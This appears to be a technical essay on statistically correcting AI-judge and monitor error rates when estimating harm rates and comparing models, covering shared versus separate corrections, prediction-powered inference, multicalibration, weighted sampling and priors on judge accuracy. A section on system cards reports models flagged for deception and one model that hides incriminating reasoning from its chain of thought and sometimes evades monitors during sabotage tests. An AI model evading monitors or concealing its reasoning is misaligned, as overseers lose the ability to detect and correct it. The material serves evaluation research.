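Fiedler applies this reasoning to AI judges that grade answers. In this study "positive" means a correct answer, so sensitivity is the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer, and specificity is the probability that it rejects a wrong one. In the study's setting, which is common, human labels exist for an incumbent model's answers but not for a challenger's. The developers measure the judge's error rates on the incumbent's answers and use them to correct both models' scores.

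When two scores are corrected with the same error rates, the difference between the corrected scores is the raw difference divided by J. The correction therefore enlarges the raw difference, including any part caused by the judge's errors. Fiedler shows that other estimators have the same problem. Any method that reuses the error rates and gives the right answer when they carry over has to divide by J.

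Fiedler proposes checking whether J is large enough on each model's answers for the correction to be stable, and whether the difference in J between the models is close to zero relative to its uncertainty. Sharing error rates between the models requires an interval for this difference that includes zero, but such an interval does not prove that sharing is safe.

In Fiedler's simulations, one model has a true lead of five points over the other, and the judge's sensitivity equals its specificity. In the first set, J is 0.05 higher for the better model. Even with this small gap, the intervals from shared correction missed the true value too often at moderate values of J, and more often as J fell. In the second set, J is 0.3 for the weaker model and up to 0.3 higher for the better one. At the largest gap, shared correction was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals were less reliable.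 Correcting each model with its own error rates removed much of the bias but gave very wide intervals. PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference that uses labels from each model, did best throughout.

Correcting the measured gap between two models can make it much less accurate. Suppose the models are right 65% and 70% of the time, and J is 0.3 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The judge accepts 54.5% of the first model's answers and 62.0% of the second's. The raw gap is 7.5 points, compared with a true gap of 5. Dividing the raw gap by the first model's J gives 25 points.

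Fiedler then used real model answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Qwen 2.5 7B was the incumbent and Gemma 3 12B the challenger, chosen because they perform similarly. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions served for calibration and the rest for testing. The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points, so a negative number means Gemma 3 appears worse.

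| Subject and judge | J, Qwen answers | J, Gemma 3 answers | True lead | Raw scores | Shared correction (95% interval) | Separate corrections (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.382 | 0.094 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.528 | 0.181 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.516 | 0.397 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
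| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | 0.671 | 0.642 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind. The raw scores already put it behind, and dividing by 0.382 made the gap about 2.6 times as large. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. The Gemma 4 judge was no more lenient, despite being from the same family as Gemma 3. It also accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers, so the cause is probably how Gemma 3 wrote its answers rather than a quirk of one judge.

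Some of the 33-point gap may be ordinary sampling error. Qwen's corrected accuracy, which used error rates from its own answers, was 57.7% when the truth was 71.8%. But the error for Gemma 3 was far larger, with a corrected accuracy of 24.4% against a true 76.6%. Fiedler's checks gave a clear warning here, since J for Gemma 3 was close to zero and the interval for the difference in J excluded zero. Even PPI++, which got the direction right, overstated Gemma 3's lead at about 14 or 15 points.

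### Why the difference in J can miss the problem

The mathematics result is more worrying because the checks looked acceptable. J was moderate or better for both models, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero with both judges. The two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 clearly behind with both judges. With the Gemma 4 judge, J differed by only 0.03. That judge's acceptance rate for correct answers was about four points lower for Gemma 3 than for the other model, and its rejection rate for wrong answers was about one point higher. Both differences lower Gemma 3's corrected score. Fiedler's bias formula gives a total bias of about −4.9 points, which almost exactly matches the actual error.

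J adds sensitivity and specificity, so opposite changes in the two can cancel in J while both shift the estimate in the same direction. Fiedler also recommends reporting both rates, and the study's figures show why developers should compare them separately. With Mistral Large as the judge in mathematics, the interval for the change in J included zero, but the one for sensitivity did not. In engineering, Mistral Large rejected 79.6% of Qwen's wrong answers and 63.7% of Gemma 3's, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The check on J did not detect this difference, and the shared correction gave Gemma 3 a lead of 20.8 points when its true lead was 1.2.

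The gap in this check matters more when harm is rare. If the hypothetical judge's sensitivity rises by two points on a new model's outputs and its specificity falls by two, J stays the same, but the corrected harm rate nearly doubles, from 3.0% to 5.9%.

### Comparisons in OpenAI's system cards

AI companies publish comparisons of this kind when they release new models. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI used the same monitor to look for deception by o3 and gpt-5-thinking in a large set of conversations representative of production traffic. The monitor read each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. Using an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, OpenAI had estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its sensitivity at 84%. The card doesn't report these measures separately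 for the two models.

These figures allow a rough test of the improvement. If they hold for o3, the monitor correctly flagged about 3.9% of its responses, and the true rate of deception was about 4.6%. For gpt-5-thinking to be equally deceptive, the monitor's sensitivity would have to have dropped to 45% or less, even if every flag was correct. That is a very large drop, so at least part of the improvement is probably real. The least reliable figure in this test is precision, because it depends on how common deception was in the validation dataset. If most of the flags on o3's traffic were false, a change in how the new model reasons could explain much of the fall in the flag rate.

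The same question arises for GPT-6 Astra, which drew about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated coding tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor, because it is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. If the monitor caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour, flags would have fallen by more than misbehaviour did. However, the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade, and Astra also did better than Sol in OpenAI's other alignment tests. Astra probably does misbehave less than Sol, but the flags alone aren't enough to conclude that it misbehaves half as often.

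OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses a better design for isolating the effect of the model. OpenAI took conversations with GPT-5.4, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the new replies automatically. This keeps the requests fixed, but the judge's error rates can still change because the replies are different. The results suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often. OpenAI suspects that its process for removing personal details creates false positives that may be "differentially affecting" the two models, which would be differential misclassification.

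A separate test on difficult prompts appears to have produced a false deterioration. The share of replies that passed the check for hateful content fell from 94.3% with GPT-5.4 to 86.8% with GPT-5.5. OpenAI investigated and traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Developers have more reason to investigate a drop like this before a release than an unexpected improvement, so false improvements are probably more likely to go undetected.

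OpenAI's validation of its monitor for coding agents also shows how much sensitivity can depend on the severity of the misbehaviour. On 21 real internal transcripts that OpenAI had labelled severity 3 out of 4, the monitor gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6% of runs. On 63 borderline transcripts, it did so in 69% of runs. If a new model's misbehaviour shifted from severity 3 to borderline, the monitor's sensitivity would fall by nearly 29 percentage points, more than twice the loss in the false-improvement example.

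### The case for reusing a judge's accuracy

The main argument for reusing a judge's measured error rates is that it saves human labeling. To detect the invented judge's drop in sensitivity from 0.717 to 0.60 with 80% power, developers would need about 250 harmful outputs from each model. At a harm rate of 3%, they would have to label roughly 8,500 random conversations per model to find that many, and do it again at the next release. Fiedler notes that if models share error rates, a new model needs no new human labels.

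Separate error rates also make the corrected estimate less precise. In Fiedler's mathematics test with Mistral Large, separate corrections gave a more accurate estimate than the shared one, but the interval was about twice as wide. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* measured error rates for each prompt from 48 answers. For one comparison, the corrected effect was 3.2 points with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, which is too wide to show which prompt was better. If there is reason to think the shared correction's bias is small, that bias may be preferable to so much noise.

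Some judges seem stable across similar models. *Causal Judge Evaluation* calibrated a cheap judge, GPT-4.1-nano, on answers from Llama 3.3 70B to nearly 5,000 prompts, then tested whether the judge's average error was zero on other models' answers to the same prompts. The calibration passed for a rerun of the same model, for the same model with a different system prompt, and for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a model set up to give poor and confusing answers, which the judge overrated by 31 points out of 100 but still correctly ranked last.

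This is limited evidence for reuse. The three configurations that passed were all Llama models, the reference scores came from GPT-5 rather than people, and the outcome was average quality, which is much easier to estimate than the rate of a rare harm. A good result for one set of models also leaves the next model untested. Published accuracy figures can also be tied to particular models. For example, Lee and colleagues estimated the sensitivity and specificity of current judges from comparisons in which one of the two answers always came from Alpaca-13B, an early open chatbot.

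As a compromise, Fiedler proposes measuring the judge on several models first and using the same error rates across models only if they prove stable, which gives up part of the saving. *Causal Judge Evaluation* suggests a check that needs fewer labels, 50 to 200 for each new model, which is enough to detect an error of 31 points. But for the invented judge, a random sample of 200 conversations would include about six harmful ones, and the estimate of average error would be accurate only to within about two percentage points, four times the size of the false improvement.

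## Adjusting for case mix with subgroups and with labels from the traffic

Developers who can't get fresh labels for every release can try to make better use of the ones they have. A judge's measured error rates are averages over different kinds of item, and some kinds can be identified by topic, language, length or source model before anyone reads the item. If the traffic differs from the validation set only in the shares of these kinds, developers can correct for the difference without new labels. They need labels from the traffic itself if it differs in something less visible, such as severity.

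### Correcting each group separately

Developers sort the validation set into groups, for example by topic, and measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each one. They then sort the traffic the same way, apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to each group's flag rate, and add up the results:

harm rate = sum, over the groups, of (share of the traffic × corrected harm rate in the group)

*Measurement Without Random Validation Samples* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) gives this formula and its conditions. The judge's error rates must be stable within each group, but the group's size and harm rate can change. The validation set must also contain harmful and harmless items from every group in the traffic, and the judge must do better than chance in each group.

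Suppose 8% of the invented judge's traffic is about medicines, and this topic contains all the near-misses and half of the level-3 items. The judge then has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.80 on medicines, compared with 0.775 and 0.98 on everything else. When the news story from the earlier example doubles the near-misses to 14% of the traffic, the flag rate rises to 6.6%. Correcting this flag rate with the judge's true overall error rates from before the story gives an estimated harm rate of 4.8%. Correcting each topic separately gives 6.7% on medicines and 2.4% elsewhere. Medicines now make up 15% of the traffic, so the total is 3.0%, which matches the true harm rate.

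Grouping by topic doesn't help with the new model whose harmful outputs are all at level 3. If these outputs are still spread over the topics as before, the correction by topic gives 2.5%, the same wrong answer as the overall correction. Outside medicines, half of the harmful items used to be at level 4 and now none are, but the size of each topic has not changed. Developers can't group the traffic by severity instead, because they don't know how severe the harmful items are until someone has labelled them.

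The judge's own score is an imperfect substitute. An extension of the method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* sorts items into equal-sized groups by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates in each. This should help with hard items when their difficulty lowers the judge's confidence. But if the judge confidently passes a mildly harmful conversation, it is grouped with the plainly harmless ones.

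Grouping gives developers more chances to notice a problem, because any group can produce an impossible corrected harm rate, below 0% or above 100%. For a judge that gives scores, stable error rates also require the scores in the traffic to look like some mixture of the scores for harmful and harmless validation items. Dell and Rambachan point out that the alternative assumption, a stable calibration curve, can't be tested this way without labels from the traffic. However, passing the test is only weak evidence that error rates are stable. The new model passes it in both topics.

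Small groups also make the error rates noisy. Five topics, four languages, three lengths and two source models make 120 combinations, so a validation set with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items would have about eight of each per combination. With a true specificity of 0.98, most combinations would show no false flags. Developers therefore have to pick a few groups, preferably ones that differ in judge accuracy and are likely to change in their share of traffic.

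### Multicalibration

Another approach is to adjust the judge's scores so that they are right on average in many overlapping groups at once. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 30% of the items with a score of 0.3 are harmful. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires the same within every group on a list. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) expresses this as a condition on the residuals (the true label, 1 or 0, minus the score), which must average zero within each band of scores in every group.

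Real scores meet this requirement only approximately. The definition in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) limits a group's mean squared calibration error to a chosen tolerance divided by the group's share of the data. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the typical error can be up to 1.4 percentage points in a group that makes up half the data, but up to 10 points in a group that makes up 1%. The guarantee is therefore weakest for small groups, which is a problem if one of them later makes up more of the traffic.

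Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, use multicalibration to estimate how common a category is in a new population. They show that corrections that rely on stable error rates fail under covariate shift, where the mix of items changes but an item with given features is as likely to be harmful as before. Multicalibration is enough to remove the bias in this case.

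The estimated harm rate is the average score over the traffic, so its error is the average residual over the traffic. That average is a sum over combinations of group and score, each weighted by its share of the traffic. If the average residual is zero in every combination, the sum is zero whatever the weights are. With ordinary calibration, scores may be too high in one group and too low in another, and the two errors cancel only while the groups keep their old shares. Kern (2023), in *New Techniques for Combining Data From Different Samples*, summarised the general result as "Multicalibration persists under covariate shift".

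In a simulation by Linder and colleagues, the bias of standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while the bias of the multicalibrated estimate stayed near zero. This mainly confirms the theory. Their two tests on real data are more informative. In one, they used the American Community Survey to estimate the share of people in work in different US states, and in the other, a language model classified political texts from four countries. Multicalibration substantially reduced the bias in both, which is encouraging because states and countries differ in many ways that no researcher chose. But employment is common, so the first test provides little evidence about how well the method works for harms that occur in 3% of conversations or fewer.

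Linder and colleagues also advise that the calibration data should cover the main features on which the target populations may differ. The news story shows the error that can result when the data don't. Before the story, 30% of the flagged conversations about medicines were harmful, as were 6.7% of the unflagged ones. Doubling the near-misses lowers these shares to 18% and 3.4%. A method calibrated by topic on the old traffic would still use the old shares and estimate a harm rate of 3.7%, when the true rate is 3.0%. A single calibration curve for all traffic would give 3.5%. Calibrating by topic makes the estimate slightly worse because medicines used to be the more harmful topic and there are now more conversations about them.

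Calibration by topic would have been exactly right if harmful and harmless conversations on the topic had both doubled. To correct for the news story, the method would need a feature that separates near-misses from harmful conversations, and anyone who had such a feature could use it to build a better judge.

*Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a simulation with several domains. Labels from other domains can in principle correct the estimate when the domains differ only in their mix of observed features, but if the relation between the machine's label and the truth also varies across domains, no weighting of the data removes all the bias.

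Multicalibration is practical at scale. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta runs in production and that doesn't need a hand-written list of groups. It is less clear whether a given judge needs multicalibration. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* reports that models with well-calibrated scores tend to be fairly multicalibrated already, and that post-processing helps poorly calibrated models. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* reports less bias and better performance on five benchmarks, but its judges chose the better of two answers, which is a different task from finding rare harm.

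### Labels drawn from the traffic

A random sample of the traffic has the right case mix, including the severity that developers can't observe beforehand. Dell and Rambachan call this kind of validation sample the cleanest framework, and their own test shows what can happen without one. A model they trained on 1,064 survey clusters in Kenya to predict living standards lost little accuracy in other parts of Kenya, but in another country it lost about 80% of its advantage over guessing the average.

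Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines such a sample with the judge's labels on all the traffic. Its basic form, the difference estimator, takes the flag rate in all the traffic and subtracts the average difference between the judge's labels and the human labels in the sample. On the invented judge's traffic that difference is 2.35 points, which brings the flag rate of 5.35% down to the true 3.0%. The method needs no assumption about sensitivity or specificity, but the labels must come from the target traffic because the average difference changes with the case mix. In the enriched set, half of the items are harmful but the judge flags only 46.85%, so using labels from that set would raise the 5.35% flag rate by 3.15 points, to 8.5%.

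When the labelled items are a random sample of the same population, Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. For the invented judge with 1,000 random labels, the 95% interval would be about ±1.8 percentage points with Rogan–Gladen and ±1.2 with PPI. Counting the harmful items among the 1,000 without using the judge would give ±1.1. The judge is wrong on 4% of conversations and only 3% are harmful, so correcting for its errors adds more noise than using its verdicts removes.

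PPI++ avoids this by weighting the judge's labels according to how useful they are. The best weight here is about 0.4, and the interval shrinks to ±0.9, which saves about a quarter of the labels compared with simple counting. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that a judge is worthwhile if the squared correlation between its labels and human labels is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The invented judge's value is only 0.27 despite its 96% accuracy, which is lower than the 97% it would get by always answering "harmless".

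Arawjo's software also does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels. Developers need many more labels when harm is rare. At a harm rate of 3%, a random sample of 15 conversations would contain no harmful ones about 63% of the time.

In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (November 2026), Zhu, Hu and colleagues tested whether a large body of machine labels could make up for a human sample with the wrong composition, using simulated people instead of judges. They gave GPT-4o the profiles of participants in three experiments on foreign-policy decisions and had it answer in the participants' place. They then drew human samples that over-represented certain respondents, such as conservatives, men or the highly educated. PPI adjusted each sample's estimate of the experimental effect by the difference between the simulated effect for everyone and that for the people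 sampled.

Over 120,000 draws, the adjustment moved the estimate in the right direction 53.9% of the time but brought it closer to the full human result only 40.7% of the time, because it sometimes overshot. The average error was higher with PPI in every experiment and at every sample size. When the human sample was 5% of the respondents, the typical error was 0.185 without the adjustment and 0.221 with it.

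Zhu and colleagues suggest that the effects may have differed little between types of respondent, which would have left little skew to correct. They also gave the simulated answers full weight in this test, although the best weight in their balanced samples was only 0.11 or 0.12. A good judge with a tuned weight would probably do better. Still, the result is a reason not to expect machine labels to fix a skewed human sample. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) notes that existing PPI methods have no general way of handling covariate shift between the labelled and unlabelled data, and proposes ways to do so. Correcting for covariate shift also requires features that capture what changed.

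### Choosing which conversations to label

Labels from the traffic don't have to come from a simple random sample. Developers can label suspicious conversations more often, provided they know each conversation's chance of selection and weight its label accordingly. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The system estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy.

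Pinterest's existing safety models give each item a risk score. The system is more likely to sample items with higher scores and more views, and it divides each sampled item's contribution to the estimate by its probability of selection. An item ten times as likely to be chosen therefore counts a tenth as much. The score affects only which items get labeled, so a bad score widens the interval without biasing the estimate. In three policy areas, sampling by both score and views raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 compared with sampling by views alone.

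*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about a model's stated confidence. Even badly calibrated confidence can be useful for dividing items into strata, because the validity comes from random selection within each stratum. If reviewers label 100 of the invented judge's 5,350 flags and find 40 harmful, those labels alone are consistent with anything from 0.7% to 98.9% of the flags being harmful. The 40% is a good estimate for the remaining flags only if the 100 were chosen at random.

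Developers can use even a yes-or-no judge to choose which conversations to label. If they label 500 flagged and 500 unflagged conversations from the invented judge's traffic and weight them properly, the interval for the harm rate is ±0.8 points. Wu and Resnick also mention Neyman allocation, which takes more labels from strata that are larger or more mixed. Here, that would be about 230 flagged and 770 unflagged conversations, and the interval would narrow to ±0.7 points. Simple counting in a random sample would need more than 2,000 labels to match that.

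Accuracy figures computed without the weights do not describe the traffic when the sample was chosen by judge output. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives this warning about its own check, which sampled answers evenly across the judges' score levels.

Pinterest's system relies on labels from a language model, a weakness that matters more for AI judges. The weighting therefore gives an unbiased estimate only of what that model would label as violating. Dobi and colleagues describe the Rogan–Gladen correction as optional. In production they prefer to leave it out and monitor the model's error rates, using expert-labelled sets and a random subsample of each day's items that people check. They report that daily changes in many policy areas come less from sampling error than from label quality and shifts in topic, and that a larger sample alone does not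 help when label quality is the problem.

### Checking the flags

Reviewers can get useful labels with the least work by labeling flagged conversations, because such a large share of them are harmful. For the invented judge, the validation figures imply that reviewers should find 3,420 of 5,350 flags correct, or 64%. On the real traffic, only 40% are correct.

Reviewing a hundred randomly chosen flags would take an afternoon or two and would be enough to show developers that their validation figures don't fit the traffic. Reviewers would confirm about 40 of the flags, with a 95% interval from roughly 31% to 50%. The prediction is uncertain too. With 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless validation items, it could be from 48% to 80%, which makes the 24-point gap between the predicted and confirmed shares about two and a half standard errors. With 10,000 of each, the gap would be more than four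 standard errors.

They would also learn roughly how far off the specificity is. If 60% of the flags are false, false flags make up 3.2% of the traffic, and since nearly all the traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate must be a little over 3%. But correcting only the specificity would move the estimate from 3.6% to 2.3%, further from the truth, because the errors in sensitivity and specificity had partly offset each other.

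The check gives almost no information about the judge's sensitivity, even when the judge passes it. The number of correct flags depends on the harm rate multiplied by the sensitivity, and many pairs of values give the same product. If reviewers had confirmed exactly the predicted 64% of flags, the 3,420 correct flags could have come from 3,600 harmful conversations, of which the judge caught 95%, or from 6,840, of which it caught half. Both cases would have the same flag rate and precision, and a specificity of about 0.98, but the true harm rate would be nearly twice as high in the second.

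The new model's false improvement goes undetected in the same way. Its developers, using the judge's true error rates on the old model, would expect 35.7% of the flags on the new model to be right, and 36.0% actually are. No practical number of labelled flags would reveal that the judge's sensitivity had dropped from 0.717 to 0.60.

Measuring sensitivity requires reading conversations that the judge passed. In the invented judge's traffic, 850 of the 94,650 unflagged conversations are harmful, or about 1 in 111, compared with the 1 in 525 expected from the validation figures. A sample of 1,000 would contain about nine harmful conversations instead of the expected two, which is enough to show that the judge misses more than expected. Measuring how much more takes a larger sample. Labelling about 370 flagged conversations gives the judge's precision to within five points, but estimating its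 sensitivity that closely takes about 7,000 unflagged conversations, even if the precision is already known exactly.

Sampling by score can reduce this reviewing work if the judge gives a score and most of the missed harm lies just below the threshold. If it raised the share of harmful items sixfold, the smallest gain at Pinterest, reviewers would find a harmful conversation in about every 19 unflagged ones they read. However, the sample would rarely include misses with very low scores, such as a plainly harmful conversation in a language that the judge handles badly. When it did include one, the item's large weight could make the estimate jump. Dobi and colleagues note that a few heavily weighted items can have this effect when the violation is very rare, and they keep the sampled items on file for people to check.

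## How much to widen a prior on judge accuracy

Reviewers may have to read thousands of unflagged conversations to measure a judge's sensitivity on deployment traffic, so developers often have to rely on a validation set that differs from that traffic. They can allow for the difference by stating more uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Bayesian analysts express this uncertainty as a prior, a probability distribution over an unknown quantity's possible values that they set before looking at the data at hand.

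The correction needs priors because unlabelled traffic supplies only a flag rate, while the harm rate, sensitivity and specificity are all unknown. Gelman and Carpenter (2020) point out in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* that a count of positive results can't determine all three. Given the flag rate, each pair of sensitivity and specificity values implies a harm rate, and the prior determines how much weight each pair gets. More traffic makes the flag rate more precise but does little to narrow the range of harm rates.

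Analysts often start from a flat prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) uses one for the sensitivity and specificity of automated judges. Although a flat prior is wide, validation counts soon outweigh it. If the invented judge raises 20 false flags on 1,000 harmless validation items, the updated distribution puts 95% of its weight on specificities between 0.969 and 0.987. The judge's specificity on the traffic is 0.967, just below that range.

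That distribution is correct for the validation population but too narrow as a prior for the deployment traffic. The usual interval is also too narrow, because the counts behind both contain no information about how much the two populations differ.

### A model of the shift

The missing uncertainty can go in as a random shift. The model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), so that no shift can push a probability below 0 or above 1:

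log-odds of traffic sensitivity = log-odds of validation sensitivity + shift

The shift has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation tau. Specificity has its own shift. If tau is zero, the model assumes stable error rates. If tau is 0.5, a shift of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.65.

Suppose the validation set is so large that the judge's error rates on it are known exactly. With tau at 0.5, the invented judge's specificity of 0.98 becomes a 95% range of about 0.948 to 0.992 on the traffic. If sensitivity stays at 0.95 and the flag rate is 5.35%, the corrected harm rate ranges from about 0.2% to 4.9%. The usual interval with 10,000 validation items of each kind was 3.3% to 3.9%, which excluded the true rate of 3.0%.

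Sensitivity widens to a range of 0.877 to 0.981, but this matters much less, because the harm rate moves only between 3.5% and 3.9% when specificity is held at 0.98.

A finite validation set adds sampling error. On the log-odds scale, the variance of a proportion p estimated from n items is roughly 1 / (n × p × (1 − p)). For specificity measured on 1,000 harmless items, this is 0.051, compared with 0.25 for the shift. Including it raises the total standard deviation from 0.50 to 0.55, so adding more validation items would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

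### The average and the next setting

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they combine studies from different hospitals. A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the true value varies from study to study around an average. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, argue that analysts too often report only the average, when readers usually want to know what to expect in a new setting. In their example, 14 studies compared people with eating disorders and healthy controls on switching between tasks. The average difference was 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.55. The interval for the true difference in a new study was wider, from −0.12 to 0.84, so the true difference there might be zero.

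*When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives the usual formula for this prediction interval:

average ± t × √(between-study variance + squared standard error of the average)

Here t comes from a t-distribution with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are studies. More studies shrink the standard error but don't remove the between-study variance, so the interval never shrinks to zero width. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) applies the same reasoning to text classifiers, with test datasets in place of studies.

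For language models, the prediction interval for a new study can be much wider than the interval for the average. *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions* combined 39 studies and found an average score of 63.7%, with an interval from 60.3% to 67.1%. The prediction interval ran from 29.7% to 91.7%. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* used only a few studies to estimate GPT-4's average sensitivity in psychiatric screening at 0.83, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.97. The prediction interval was 0.02 to 1.00, which covers almost every possible value. These models are old, and the tasks differ from judging outputs, but anyone planning to use a model in a new clinic would need the prediction interval.

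When a developer has only one validation set, the judge's accuracy on that set and on the traffic both vary around the average, so the shift between them has √2 times the standard deviation of a single setting. If tau, the standard deviation of the shift, is 0.5, the between-setting standard deviation is about 0.35.

### An antibody survey with an uncertain test

Gelman and Carpenter reanalysed a case in which this uncertainty changed the conclusion. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 (1.5%) tested positive. After adjusting for differences between the sample and the county's population, the researchers estimated in their first report that between 2.5% and 4.2% of residents had been infected, or 50 to 85 times the number of reported cases.

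Gelman and Carpenter began with the test's validation counts: 399 negatives among 401 people known to be uninfected and 103 positives among 122 known to be infected. With flat priors, these counts gave a 95% interval for prevalence of 0% to 1.8%. Two false positives in 401 was consistent with a false-positive rate high enough to explain most or all of the survey's 50 positives.

That analysis still assumed that the test worked equally well everywhere. A revised report on the survey included 13 studies of specificity and 3 of sensitivity, and their results varied too much for the error rates to be constant. Gelman and Carpenter therefore gave each study its own specificity or sensitivity, with log-odds drawn from a normal distribution, and treated the survey as one more study. With weak priors on the between-study standard deviations, which allowed values of around 1, the interval for prevalence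 became 0% to 16%.

If 1.5% of people test positive, the infection rate could still be 16% if the test detects fewer than one infection in ten. Three studies were too few to rule that out under weak priors, and the interval for the survey's sensitivity went down to 6.5%. Gelman and Carpenter thought a value that low was unrealistic. They switched to priors that favoured standard deviations of about 0.3 or less, and with these priors a typical sensitivity would vary between about 0.78 and 0.87. The interval for prevalence narrowed to between 0.1% and 2.1%.

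So a weak prior on the variation is not always the safe choice, and sensitivity can matter even at low prevalence if the prior lets sensitivity fall close to the false-positive rate. But by pooling the studies, the original researchers set the variation to exactly zero, which is a much stronger assumption than either prior.

### How much unlimited validation labels are worth

Because tau doesn't shrink as the validation set grows, there is a ceiling on what validation labels can contribute. With unlimited labels, the variance of the log-odds of traffic specificity is tau squared. If developers instead labelled N harmless conversations from the traffic and used nothing else, the variance would be about 1 / (N × p × (1 − p)), where p is the specificity. The two are equally informative when these variances match:

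N = 1 / (tau² × p × (1 − p))

With tau at 0.5 and a specificity of 0.98, N is 1 / (0.25 × 0.0196), or about 204. For a sensitivity of 0.95, it is 1 / (0.25 × 0.0475), or about 84. Unlimited validation labels therefore provide about as much information as 204 harmless and 84 harmful conversations from the traffic. The judge would make only about four mistakes on a traffic sample of either size, and that number is close to 1 / tau² for any accurate judge. The normal approximation is rough with so few mistakes, but it gives the right order of magnitude.

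A random sample of about 210 conversations from the invented judge's traffic would contain about 204 harmless ones. Labelling the sample would take an afternoon or two and could provide as much information about specificity, the more important error rate here, as a validation set of any size. The validation set is harder to replace for sensitivity, because finding 84 harmful conversations would take about 2,800 random labels. It can also be worth more for specificity when false flags are very rare, at most about 10,000 labels if specificity is 0.9996.

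Clinical researchers found such ceilings when they tried to recruit fewer control patients by reusing those from earlier trials. *Summarizing historical information on controls in clinical trials* (2010) uses the variation between trials to calculate how many new patients the old ones can replace, and the most they could ever replace. In multiple sclerosis, Gsteiger, Neuenschwander and colleagues (2013) had 1,936 control patients from nine earlier trials, who could replace about 45 new ones. A more homogeneous group of 412 patients from five trials could replace about 63. Likewise, a small validation set that resembles the traffic can be more informative than a large one that doesn't.

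### Discounting the validation data instead

A power prior reaches a similar result by giving each old observation less than full weight. The analyst raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0, which discards the old data, and 1, which pools them with the new data at full weight. For simple counts, this means multiplying each count by that power. With a power of 0.17, 20 false flags on 1,000 harmless validation items would count as 3.4 false flags on 170 items.

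Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, proved that the two approaches give identical results for normally distributed data if the power is chosen correctly:

power = 1 / (1 + 2 × between-setting variance × n / variance of one observation)

The factor of 2 appears because the old and new settings both vary around a common average. It disappears when tau is the standard deviation of the shift itself. The variance of one observation on the log-odds scale is about 1 / (p × (1 − p)), so the power becomes 1 / (1 + tau² × n × p × (1 − p)). With tau at 0.5 and 1,000 validation items in each class, the right power is about 0.17 for specificity and 0.08 for sensitivity. The harmless items are then worth about 170 traffic labels and the harmful ones about 78. If 0.5 were the between-setting standard deviation instead, the most that any number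 of validation items could be worth would halve, to about 102 traffic labels for harmless items and 42 for harmful ones.

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived an equivalent rule by finding the power that best predicts the new data. For a single unknown probability, old data can count for at most 1 / (2D) observations, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the old and new distributions are. Averaged over shifts with standard deviation tau, D is approximately p × (1 − p) × tau² / 2, which again gives 84 and 204.

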